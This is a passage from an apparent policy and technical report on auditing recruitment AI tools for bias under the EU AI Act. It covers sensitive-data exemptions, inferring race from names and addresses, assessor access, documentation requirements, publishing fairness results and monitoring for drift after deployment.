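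The original Act offered this exemption only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers and to other AI systems, under the same conditions, because bias can also come from the way an organisation uses a tool. An employer may now process data on applicants' ethnic origin to check a tool it has bought, but Article 4a does not require it to. The exemption already applies, so that providers can prepare for the duties that begin in December 2027.

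Data protection authorities had reservations about the extension. DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) reports that they warned against the Commission's proposal to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The legislators kept the stricter wording. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also wanted to confine the exemption to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The final text comes fairly close to this, as deployers may use the exemption only for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. In recruitment, though, almost any bias against an ethnic group would qualify.

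Another objection is that providers decide for themselves what is strictly necessary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that they may apply the rule inconsistently, at the expense of data protection. Providers are just as likely to avoid collecting ethnic data, perhaps on legal advice, and then nobody finds out how their tools treat ethnic minorities. They would break both the AI Act and the GDPR if they collected the data to correct a bias and then used them for something else, as *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) explains, and an authority could later dispute whether they needed the data at all.

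The safeguards also hinder outside checks. Article 4a mentions providers and deployers but not assessors, and it forbids access by "other parties". It is unclear how this fits with Annex VII, under which a notified body can have full access to the training and test data. To avoid the problem, the assessor could write the test program and the provider could run it, so that only the totals for each group leave the company.

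Deletion also prevents a later assessor from repeating the test on the same records. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the exemption assumes a provider will bring in sensitive data briefly, measure the bias and delete the data, whereas AI agents need continual checks. A CV-screening tool retrained every month needs them too. The provider can at least keep totals for large groups, because these no longer identify anybody.

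### Surveys and trusted third parties

The most direct substitute for missing records is to ask applicants for the information. Some will not answer, which distorts the result if the decision to answer is related to how the tool treats them. Suppose the tool invites 30% of the ethnic majority and 20% of a minority. Minority applicants with weaker CVs may be more afraid to state their origin, so that 60% of the minority applicants the tool invites have stated it, but only 30% of those it rejects have. Out of 1,000 minority applicants, the survey then covers 120 of the 200 invited and 240 of the 800 rejected, and the minority's selection rate appears to be 33%. If majority applicants answer regardless of their prospects, their measured rate stays at about 30%, so the tool appears to favour the minority by 3 percentage points when it actually selects them at a rate 10 points lower.

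Employers can reduce this problem by asking before the tool makes its decision, explaining the purpose and storing the answers separately from the application. They should also report how many people declined to answer.

Another option is to ask a trusted third party that already holds the data. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used an algorithm to sort students into risk categories, which its staff considered when choosing whom to investigate. After concerns about bias against students with a non-European migration background, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands for help. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how the statistics office supplied totals by country of birth and origin for five years between 2014 and 2022, so the auditors never saw an individual student's background. Students counted as having a non-European migration background if they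 or at least one parent had been born outside Europe.

This protects privacy better than handing over records, and the labels don't depend on who chose to answer a survey. However, an auditor who gets only totals can make only the comparisons somebody requested. If the totals are broken down by origin but not by origin and sex together, the auditor can't see a gap that affects only minority women. DUO is a public agency, and a private vendor would need a similar arrangement with an office that can match its applicants to official records.

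### Guessing race from a name and an address

American lenders may generally not ask about race or ethnicity except for mortgages, so regulators have inferred it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). If s is a person's surname and g the area where they live, the probability that they belong to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area, and the sum runs over all groups.

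Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.3% of all Black residents and 0.1% of all white residents. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for Black and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for white, so the probability that the person is Black is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.06), or 67%. An auditor can use this probability as a weight or label the person Black.

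The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is often false because relatives live near one another. It also needs census tables that several European countries, including France, do not have. An ethnic origin inferred from a name is probably still sensitive data under the GDPR, so a European provider cannot use the method to avoid Article 4a.

A method that assigns most people to the correct group can still give the wrong verdict on fairness. Suppose 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants apply, and the tool invites 30% of the majority and 23% of the minority. The true gap is 7 percentage points, which exceeds a tolerance of 5. The auditor's method correctly labels 95% of the majority and 80% of the minority.

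| | Labelled majority | Labelled minority |
|---|---|---|
| Truly majority | 8,550 | 450 |
| Truly minority | 200 | 800 |
| Invited, if mislabelled people fare like the rest of their true group | 2,611 (29.8%) | 319 (25.5%) |

The measured gap is 4.3 points, although the labels are right for 93.5% of applicants. More than a third of the people labelled "minority" belong to the majority, and their higher selection rate raises that group's average. A larger sample makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around 4.3 and the tool passes the equivalence test.

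Here the measured gap is the true gap of 7 points multiplied by the difference in the minority's share between the two labelled groups, 7 × (0.64 − 0.023) = 4.3 points. An auditor who knew those shares, perhaps from a small survey, could divide the measured gap by that difference, 0.617, to recover the true gap.

That correction fails if the errors are related to the tool's decisions. Suppose the tool gives lower scores to applicants from certain districts with many minority residents. The 450 mislabelled majority applicants mostly live in those districts, and the tool invites only 20% of them. The 200 mislabelled minority applicants mostly live elsewhere, and the tool invites 30% of them. The overall selection rates are still 30% and 23%, a gap of 7 points, but the measured gap is now 9.7 points, and the correction would raise it to almost 16.

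### Inferred race in North Carolina

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in real data. They used North Carolina's voter register, which records names and self-reported race, and matched about 1.85 million voters in 100 zip codes with the average monthly car insurance premium for a driver of the same age and sex in their zip code. They then inferred each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names.

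Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% were Black, but it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

Xin and colleagues proved that, apart from chance, an average for an inferred group combines the averages of everyone who ends up in it:

measured effect for group j = (Σ n(k→j) × βₖ) / ñⱼ,

where βₖ is the true effect for group k, n(k→j) the number of people from group k labelled j, and ñⱼ the total number labelled j. To isolate this mixing, they gave all voters the average premium of their self-reported group and compared the inferred groups. They then repeated the comparison with the premiums from the insurance data. The table gives the extra monthly premium compared with white voters.

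| Group | Self-reported race | Inferred race, mixing only | Inferred race, insurance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

Using inferred race exaggerated the difference for Black voters by 29%, and by slightly more after adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment. Mixing alone would have hidden about a third of the difference. The likely reason for the exaggeration is that the method tends to wrongly assign people to the most common group where they live, so the comparison is partly between neighbourhoods.

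That pattern has an unusually strong effect in these data because the premiums vary only by zip code, age and sex. With a CV-screening tool that ignores addresses, the gap would be more likely to shrink, which is the more dangerous error for a certificate because it lets unfair tools pass.

The estimated gap also depends on how an auditor turns probabilities into groups. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out when inferred groups bias the estimate, and proposed weighting each person by their probabilities instead of assigning them to one group. According to Xin and colleagues, the same research showed that the estimate can change a lot with the probability an auditor requires before applying a label.

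Xin and colleagues conclude that auditors should use inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. A certifier could therefore investigate when the inferred gap is large, but never accept a small gap as proof of compliance. Some statisticians instead calculate the full range of gaps compatible with the inferred data, and an equivalence test could require that whole range to lie within the tolerance. The range may often be too wide for any tool to pass, but its width would show the provider how much better data could help.

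### Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done

An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, which researchers call the selective labels problem. In the earlier example, the tool invited 45 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. Interviews might show that 40 of the invited men and 16 of the invited women were qualified. An assessor can use these figures to check predictive parity, which concerns only the people invited. Equal opportunity also depends on how many qualified people the tool rejected, which the interviews don't show.

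If none of the 76 rejected women was qualified, the tool found all the qualified women. If all 76 were, it found 16 of 92, or 17%. For men, the range is 42% to 100%. The equal opportunity gap could therefore range from 83 percentage points against women to 58 against men. Adding more invited applicants to the data would not narrow this range.

The best remedy is to interview a random sample of rejected applicants. Suppose 10,000 women apply, the tool invites 2,400, and 1,600 of those are qualified. The employer also interviews 380 of the 7,600 women the tool rejected, one in 20, and finds 20 qualified. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 400 qualified women whom the tool missed. The tool therefore found 1,600 of an estimated 2,000 qualified women, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 87%, which is too wide for a tolerance of 5 points but much better than no information.

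The extra interviews take the employer's time but don't disadvantage the applicants. The same method would be more expensive for lenders, because they would have to lend to people their model predicts will default. An easier check for a CV-screening tool is to have recruiters rate a random sample of the rejected applications blind, as with biased records, but this measures the recruiters' opinions rather than the applicants' performance in the job. A provider that can do neither should report selection rates and leave equal opportunity off the certificate.

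### Documents, queries and full access

An assessor who has only the documents can check whether the provider chose sensible groups, set its tolerance in advance and calculated correctly. If the file states that the tool invited 1,890 of 6,300 men and 1,701 of 6,300 women, the assessor can work out that the 90% interval for the gap in invitation rates runs from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but has to trust that the four counts are accurate.

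An assessor with query access can submit applications and count the decisions directly. Queries also allow the name-swapping test for counterfactual fairness, which past records do not. Suppose the assessor submits each of 1,000 CVs under a man's name and a woman's, and the decision changes for 40 of them. The man's version does better in 30 cases and the woman's in 10. Using a man's name therefore raises the success rate by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The standard error would be about 2 points with separate groups of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It is smaller here because the two versions of each CV differ only in the name. The test shows that the tool reacts to names, but it doesn't measure the gap between real men and real women. If the tool also returns its internal scores, an assessor may need fewer queries.

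With access to the model and the data, the assessor can look for causes. They might find in the training records that the tool learned to penalise career breaks, or that some of the test CVs were also in the training data, which would make the test worthless. The assessor can also rerun the provider's test and check development logs for earlier tests that the documentation leaves out. An assessor needs this level of access to advise on how to narrow a gap, but using it takes more skill and exposes trade secrets.

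An assessor with full access to a vendor may still lack full access to its system, because many vendors build their tools on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues studied a recruitment system that uses such a model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The vendor remains responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information needed to demonstrate it. Downloadable models solve only part of the problem, because having a model's files does not explain its decisions. For these tools, testing the finished product on suitable applicants often provides the strongest evidence available.

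Certification seems to require at least querying the tool on a well-chosen sample, because the requirement concerns what the tool does to applicants. With document review alone, the assessor would be relying on the developer's own test results.

### Samples and plans the provider cannot adjust

A provider that picks the test sample can make its system look fairer than it is. The best safeguard is for the assessor to hold the sample. Before the test, the provider deposits the exact version of the tool and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. The assessor draws applications at random from several employers' records, removes the group labels and runs the deposited version on them. The assessor then reattaches the labels and calculates the gap between groups. The provider never sees the applications, and the fingerprint lets an authority check later that the version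 on sale is the one that passed.

Article 4a does not name assessors, so to hold a sample with ethnic labels they would probably need another basis under the GDPR, such as each applicant's explicit consent. That brings back the problem of people who decline. Legislators could solve this by extending the exemption to accredited assessors and holding them to the same security and deletion duties.

The provider should also register its test plan with the assessor or an authority before anyone samples any applications. Besides the measure, groups, tolerance and confidence level, the plan should state how the test will treat applicants of unknown origin, withdrawn applications and people who applied twice. Treating everyone who declined to answer as part of the majority, for example, can move a gap by several points. If the plan has to change for unforeseen reasons, the assessor can report the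 result under both the original plan and the new one.

### Who is competent, and who pays?

Each European country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that checks that assessors are competent and impartial and keeps monitoring them. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German accreditation body, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the skills an assessor needs depend on the standard it is accredited to. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for auditing management systems, and an assessor accredited only to that standard is not competent to judge a technical system. ISO/IEC 17065 is for certifying products. The European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for the Annex VII procedure because that procedure also covers the technical documentation.

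Neither standard is specifically about fairness. A competent fairness assessor has to know some statistics and discrimination law and how employers hire, and few people know all three. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reported that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, the agency based this on only 38 interviews in five countries, so the finding shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

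The new EU rules do little to fill the gap. They classify the competences of notified bodies by type of product and by technology, and the only Annex III use they include is biometric systems. They have no category for recruitment, where the Act requires no outside assessment. An employer who wants an independently assessed tool will therefore have to judge for itself whether the assessor was competent.

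Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private companies under contract to the providers they assess. An assessor that refuses many certificates may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. Accreditation helps because an assessor can lose it, but the accreditation body sees only some of the assessor's work. The pressure to be lenient is even greater for voluntary certificates, since a provider that expects an unfavourable result can go without one. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning assessors to providers, setting a fee that does not depend on the result and barring assessors from selling the same client advice on how to pass. An assigned assessor might know less about the product than one the provider would have chosen, but that seems an acceptable trade-off.

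Independence is weaker still when there is no outside assessor. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) broadly welcomed the Commission's proposal for the AI Act but called for stronger safeguards where providers check their own systems. They also wanted the Act's vague concepts turned into verifiable criteria, because an audit has to compare a system with a baseline fixed in advance.

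### Would two assessors reach the same verdict?

Without such criteria, two honest assessors can easily disagree. One might use applicants' own answers about ethnicity while the other infers it from names. As the examples above show, a true gap of 7 points can then be measured as 4.3 or 9.7. A detailed registered plan prevents most such disagreements.

Two assessors who follow the same plan can still reach different verdicts by chance. Suppose each draws a separate sample of 6,300 men and 6,300 women. The tool invites 30% of men and 27% of women, and the tolerance is 5 points, so each assessor has an 80% chance of passing it. They reach the same verdict only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even if neither makes a mistake. When they disagree, a provider that could choose between their reports would choose the one that passes the tool.

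A certification scheme could require the two to pool their samples whenever they disagree. This keeps the false certification rate at or below 5%, because every pair of results that leads to a certificate also passes the test on the pooled sample.

Accreditation bodies could check for the remaining differences in assessors' skill as they do with testing laboratories, which receive identical samples and compare their results. They could send several assessors the same tool and applications, with a gap the organisers already know about, and see who finds it.

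## What must the documentation contain?

No notified body examines recruitment tools, so an authority that wants to check how a provider tested one has to rely on the provider's own technical documentation. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to write this documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date (shown with the 2026 changes in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The documentation must be clear enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies.

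### What Annex IV asks for

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents under nine points, several of which concern fairness. The provider has to explain its main design choices, including its assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. It also has to state where the training data came from and how it selected and labelled them. The provider of the CV-screening tool would have to disclose that the label "qualified" came from managers' past ratings, which would let an assessor look for bias in those ratings.

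The file must then describe the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics used for accuracy and for "potentially discriminatory impacts". It must also include the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Because this covers all reports, a provider that tested its tool ten times and passed once would have to file the nine failures too, although an authority may find it hard to notice a missing report.

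Annex IV also requires the provider to report the system's accuracy for specific groups, but accuracy can be misleading about fairness. In the earlier example with 100 men and 100 women, the tool was right about 85 of the men (40 qualified and invited, 45 unqualified and rejected) and 88 of the women (16 and 72). It was slightly more accurate for women, yet it invited 45% of the men and only 24% of the women. The provider has to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, and an authority should not accept accuracy as the only metric.

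Annex IV does not mention a tolerance, a confidence interval or a sample size. The tolerance should appear anyway, because the documentation must describe the risk management process under Article 9, which includes thresholds set before testing. It would also be part of the bias profile in the draft European standard. Whether the interval and the sample size appear depends largely on how detailed the provider makes its test reports. The Commission could require both without new legislation, since it may amend Annex IV where technical progress makes this necessary.

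Smaller companies may provide the same elements in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission must draw up. Notified bodies must accept this form. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. A small vendor's tool can reject as many people as a large vendor's, so the form should save companies time on descriptions but still require full test results.

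### Who can read what, and for how long

Employers receive the instructions for use, which are much shorter than the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the tool's accuracy, known circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk, and the measures for human oversight. They need to give the tool's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", which Article 13 does not define. Giving these figures seems appropriate for any tool that decides who gets an interview, but a vendor whose tool performs very differently across groups has a reason to argue otherwise.

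That phrase also affects what the public can find out. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the provider of a recruitment tool must submit its instructions for use and its declaration of conformity to an EU database, but not its test reports. Anyone can consult the database, except for entries in certain security-related areas, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A rejected applicant who knows which tool the employer used could therefore look up its selection rates for women and men, but only if the provider included them in the instructions. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 13, and could use them to make group results standard for recruitment tools.

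Equality bodies can see more, because they may request any documentation they need for their work from the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on sale. The authority must get the documentation from the provider if necessary. Equinet's guide for equality bodies has chapters on finding bias in the performance measures and in the data requirements.

The provider must keep the technical documentation for 10 years after putting the system on the market. Each member state decides how the documentation remains available if the provider goes bankrupt. The provider must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but may have to delete ethnic data even sooner. An authority that investigates a complaint after three years may therefore have a signed report but no records of the decisions it was based on. It can then recalculate the result only if the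 report gives the counts for each group.

### Guidance from other bodies

Annex IV is law, whereas most other documents on recording bias are voluntary. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. It describes sources of bias and fairness measures such as equalised odds and demographic parity, and has sections on documenting data sources and on acceptance criteria. The European standards bodies adopted it in 2023, but following it does not give a provider a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

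ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers techniques for reducing unwanted bias in systems that classify people or predict a number. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, but they apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias from the engineers' association IEEE, is also voluntary. It calls for a "bias profile", a term also used in the draft European standard. A provider that already keeps a bias profile under the IEEE standard may be able to reuse much of it, but would still have to check it against the European text.

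The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue is guidance too. It covers six dimensions: fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. It predates the final version of the AI Act, and completing its assessment does not replace the Act's own assessment procedure.

A provider that uses no harmonised standard must describe in detail how it met the requirements and list any other standards it applied. The voluntary documents can help with that description, but the provider must still decide what result is good enough.

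*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) has the same gap. It translates the Act's duties into checks that an assessor can carry out, divided into "controls", which examine documents and procedures, and "tests", which examine how a system behaves. One of the fairness tests is to verify that the provider applied fairness metrics across protected groups. A tool that invites 20% of women and 40% of men could pass this test if the provider had applied a metric and recorded the disparity.

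### A fairness record on one page

The record below is for an imaginary version of the CV-screening tool. The last column shows which entries another assessor would need in order to repeat the test on a fresh sample.

| Entry | CV-screening tool | Needed to repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and version | Sorts applications for engineering posts into "invite" and "reject". Version 4.2, which invites applicants with a score of 70 or more | Yes |
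| Groups | Women and men; people aged 50 or over and people under 50; women aged 50 or over and men under 50. Sex and age as stated by the applicants | Yes |
| Measure | Gap in selection rates | Yes |
| Reason for the measure | Other measures depend on managers' ratings, which may be biased against women | No |
| Tolerance | 5 percentage points in either direction, set on 1 March 2027, before sampling | Yes |
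| Reason for the tolerance | Keeps the impact ratio at 0.8 or above if the higher selection rate is at least 25% | No |
| Test and confidence level | Equivalence test at 95% confidence for each comparison, using a 90% interval | Yes |
| Sample | 6,300 women and 6,300 men, drawn at random from all 2026 applications for engineering posts at Danish employers with more than 250 staff. First test of this version | Yes |
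| Result for sex | Women 1,701 of 6,300 (27.0%), men 1,890 of 6,300 (30.0%). Gap 3.0 points, interval 1.7 to 4.3 | No |
| Result for age | 50 or over 810 of 3,000 (27.0%), under 50 2,781 of 9,600 (29.0%). Gap 2.0 points, interval 0.4 to 3.5 | No |
| Result for older women | Women aged 50 or over 375 of 1,500 (25.0%), men under 50 1,455 of 4,800 (30.3%). Gap 5.3 points, interval 3.2 to 7.5 | No |
| Verdict | Within the tolerance for sex and for age. Inconclusive for older women | No |
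| Remaining risk | Older women may face a gap above the tolerance. Ethnic origin and disability not tested. Results may not hold for other occupations | No |
| Responsible person | Head of testing, signed on 20 April 2027 | No |

An authority can repeat the test without the two reasons, but it needs them to judge whether the provider chose a suitable test. If the authority thinks the tolerance is too generous, it can use the counts to apply a stricter one. With a tolerance of 4 points, for example, the tool would still pass on age but not on sex, because the interval for sex extends to 4.3 points.

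The record also includes results that a summary could omit. The summary "The tool is within its tolerance for sex and age" would be true, but it would leave out that the provider also tested older women and could not show that their gap was acceptable.

### What testing revealed about a documented system

Even careful documentation can omit a problem that nobody looked for. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports on a program that recognises emotions in faces, built for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. The original software was no longer in active development, so the researchers rebuilt it from the available documentation. They tested the copy, improved it and assessed the new version with the fairness and reliability parts of the Fraunhofer catalogue.

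The documentation focused on how often the program was right and which emotions it confused. The rebuilt program chose correctly among four emotions about 54% of the time. Further tests found that its confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely more than the 25% it would have if it assigned all four the same probability. The existing records had no information on the race, sex or age of the people in the original images, so nobody could have used them to compare groups.

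The improved program was right 68% of the time, with a confidence of 79%. The researchers treat the higher confidence as an improvement, but it is now 11 points above the accuracy, which suggests that the program went from underconfident to overconfident. Buscemi and colleagues include a check for whether a system's confidence matches its performance.

The fairness results were less convincing than the overall verdict. Accuracy was 3.6 points higher for women than for men. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.9 points, with accuracy of nearly 70% for white people and 62% for Black people. The researchers called both gaps acceptable without stating how large a gap they would accept, though they set a minimum of 60% for overall accuracy. At least some of the labels for race, sex and age came from software that guesses them from a face, so the measured gaps could be wrong.

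For people over 70, accuracy was only 46%, compared with more than 68% for every younger age group. The program still met the catalogue's fairness criteria. The researchers could not find more training images of older people, and argued that this group was not the installation's main audience. They described this as a limitation that would have to be fixed before certification for other uses. Even a tolerance of 20 percentage points, if written down before the test, would have led to a different verdict for age.

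This case shows that an assessor should test the system as well as read its file. It does not show how often documents miss such problems, because it covers only one program in an art installation and the researchers assessed their own work. They also found that answering the catalogue's questions during development produced much of the documentation.

### Records for language models

A CV-screening tool built on a large language model might also write a summary of each applicant for the recruiter. If the tool invited men and women equally often but described the men as "ambitious" and the women as "helpful", a record of selection rates would not show the difference in descriptions.

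In *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) call such stereotyping a representational harm, as opposed to an allocative harm such as a lost interview. To find out what a certificate for language software should cover, they interviewed 14 experts, 12 from companies and two with an academic background. They grouped the answers into six main criteria with 18 subdivisions, covering the certification process, governance, data, project planning, modelling and evaluation, and operations.

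Under governance, the experts wanted providers to disclose known biases, the intended fields of application, the definition of fairness, the data, the model's design and what had been tested. Most of this overlaps with Annex IV. The definition of fairness is the most useful addition, because the experts favoured different ones. Four mentioned equal selection rates among comparable people, five counterfactual fairness and six some form of inclusiveness. Two certificates that called a system "fair" without defining the term could therefore refer to different properties.

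Nine of the 14 also said that fairness depends on the use, which is a problem for general-purpose models. A model's developer can record how it performs on standard tests, but only the vendor knows that it will summarise engineers' CVs in Danish. The vendor therefore needs its own record for the finished tool. It could test the summaries by adapting the name-swapping test and having reviewers who can't see the names rate how favourable each summary is. The record would then include the instructions given to the model and to the reviewers, since changing either could change the result.

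The interviews are more useful for deciding what a record should cover than for deciding what result is good enough. The criteria contain no numerical limits, and most of the experts build or sell language software. Nobody represented the people whom such software is used to assess. Four experts worried that certification would put small companies at a disadvantage. That concern is reasonable, but rejected applicants might have cared more about other things, such as being able to see the results.

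### Should the results be public?

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* proposes a public platform where everyone could see the results of self-audits. Providers would report every year, and people would see a link to the results just before using a service. Visitors could filter the results by protected characteristic and see how many people each one covered. A flag would show whether an independent auditor had checked the company's report. Each entry would also include a date, the name of the data set and an encrypted copy of the data for later audits. Authorities could check companies at random.

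*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* acknowledges that the scheme would not be easy to enforce, and two of its details need work. First, encrypting a copy of ethnic data would not let a provider in Europe keep it indefinitely, because Article 4a requires deletion. Second, the platform would need a fixed list of groups, because seven protected characteristics produce 2,186 groups if every combination counts, even with only two categories for each. The paper warns that 5,040 scores would be required, but that is the number of orders in which the seven characteristics could be listed.

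Publishing the documentation would let applicants and employers compare products. It would also help researchers notice if several vendors had the same problem, perhaps because they all used the same underlying model. If the documentation were confidential, only an authority could notice this, and only if it had time to read the files.

Companies can reasonably object that their files contain trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a model's design or the source of its training data, and applicants who knew exactly how the tool scored a CV could write one to suit it. But these objections hardly apply to the one-page record, because knowing that a tool invited 27% of women and 30% of men does not help anyone copy it. The provider might have to leave out the names of employers that supplied applications and the counts for very small groups, because these could identify individuals.

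EU law already combines secrecy with publication in some cases. The EU's AI Office supervises certain systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in its group, also developed. If the office finds that such a provider has broken the rules, it must publish the provider's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty, while taking account of confidential information. But this informs the public only about violations, and applicants also need to know how large the gap is in a tool that complies.

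A stronger objection is that publication could put careful providers at a disadvantage. The vendor in the example tested older women separately and would have to publish an inconclusive result. A competitor that tested only by sex and by age would publish two passes, and employers might prefer its tool. Comparing published gaps can also mislead if one vendor tested applications for nursing posts and another for engineering posts. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring all vendors to test the same groups for the same types of job.

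The other risk is boilerplate, meaning standard text that fits any product. For example, "we tested the system on representative data and took appropriate measures against bias" could describe almost any tool. EU AI Act Docs' *Your chatbot is about to become a liability*, an online advertisement, offers generated compliance documents for $197 and claims that consultants charge €15,000 to €50,000 for the same thing. A cheap template can help a small company organise its file, and using one for the headings is fine.

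Publication might even encourage such sentences, because lawyers would vet every word that a rejected applicant could quote in court. Numbers are a better safeguard, because a provider cannot fill in the counts, the interval and the date of the tolerance without running a test or inventing the results, and under the Act, supplying false information to an authority can lead to a fine. It is most sensible to publish the one-page record in a fixed format and keep the full file, including the model's design, for authorities and assessors.

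## What must be monitored after deployment?

A fairness certificate describes how a tool treated one sample of applicants. The gap between groups can grow later even if nobody changes the code, because different people apply, applicants adapt to the tool, or the tool learns from its own decisions. Statisticians call such changes in the data "drift".

### How a certified tool becomes unfair

Suppose the CV-screening tool again invites 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. Its certificate has a tolerance of 5 percentage points on selection rates. The employer then runs a campaign encouraging women to apply for engineering posts. Another 500 women apply, 70 of them qualified.

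| | Applicants | Qualified | Invited | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, before and after | 1,000 | 300 | 310 | 31.0% |
| Women, before | 1,000 | 260 | 282 | 28.2% |
| Women, after | 1,500 | 330 | 381 | 25.4% |

The gap doubles from 2.8 to 5.6 points and exceeds the 5-point tolerance, even though the tool's error rates have not changed and 56 more qualified women get an interview. At these error rates, the gap exceeds 5 points when the shares of men and women who are qualified differ by more than about 7 points. A provider that tracks error rates as well as selection rates can tell whether the applicants or the tool changed, if the records of who is qualified are reliable.

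Applicants can also change their behaviour because of the tool. If a careers service used mostly by men finds out which phrases the tool rewards, men's selection rate will rise even though their qualifications haven't changed.

Feedback loops are harder to notice. Suppose men and women are equally qualified, but the tool invites women at only 95% of the rate it should. Each new version is trained on the previous version's decisions and lowers women's rate by another 5%. If men's selection rate stays at 30%, women's falls to 28.5%, 27.1%, 25.7% and 24.4% over four versions. The fourth version breaches the tolerance, although no single retraining widened the gap by more than 1.5 points.

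### The duties of providers and employers

For high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider must also take measures against any feedback loop that remains. It is less clear whether Article 15 covers a vendor that retrains its tool every month and ships a new version, though Article 10 requires that vendor to look for the same problem in its training data.

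Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check whether the system still complies. The provider describes how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to impose a template for this plan. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the 2026 amendment replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. The duties for recruitment tools begin three months after that deadline. Article 72 does not specify how often to test, which test to use or what result should raise an alarm, so a useful template would have providers state all three.

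Much of the data comes from employers. Article 26 requires them to monitor the tool in line with the provider's instructions for use and to pass relevant information to the provider. If those instructions cover only crashes and downtime, the provider may never learn the selection rates. The provider should use the instructions to ask for monthly counts of applicants and invitations for each group and type of job.

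Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would narrow this to breaches that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

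The draft also treats a system as malfunctioning if it performs worse than its technical documentation states. A tool with a documented gap of 3 points would therefore be malfunctioning if the gap in use were 9 points. But a malfunction is a serious incident only if it leads to a breach of the law, and a provider could argue that no court has found such a breach. The guidance could settle this by requiring providers to report any gap confirmed to exceed the declared tolerance.

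The deadline may be much shorter for a tool sold across Europe. If the same unlawful practice harms people in at least three member states at the same time, it can count as a "widespread infringement", which the provider must report within two days. If one company developed both the tool and the general-purpose model behind it, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

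Sources disagree about when these duties begin. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 August 2028 for those products and 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which explains the 2026 date. But it did postpone the rules that make a system high-risk, so the December 2027 date is more convincing for recruitment tools.

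If a tool for private employers is exempt from the initial assessment because it went on sale before December 2027, it is also exempt from these duties. The oldest tools may therefore be the least monitored.

### When does a change require a new assessment?

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in that assessment do not count.

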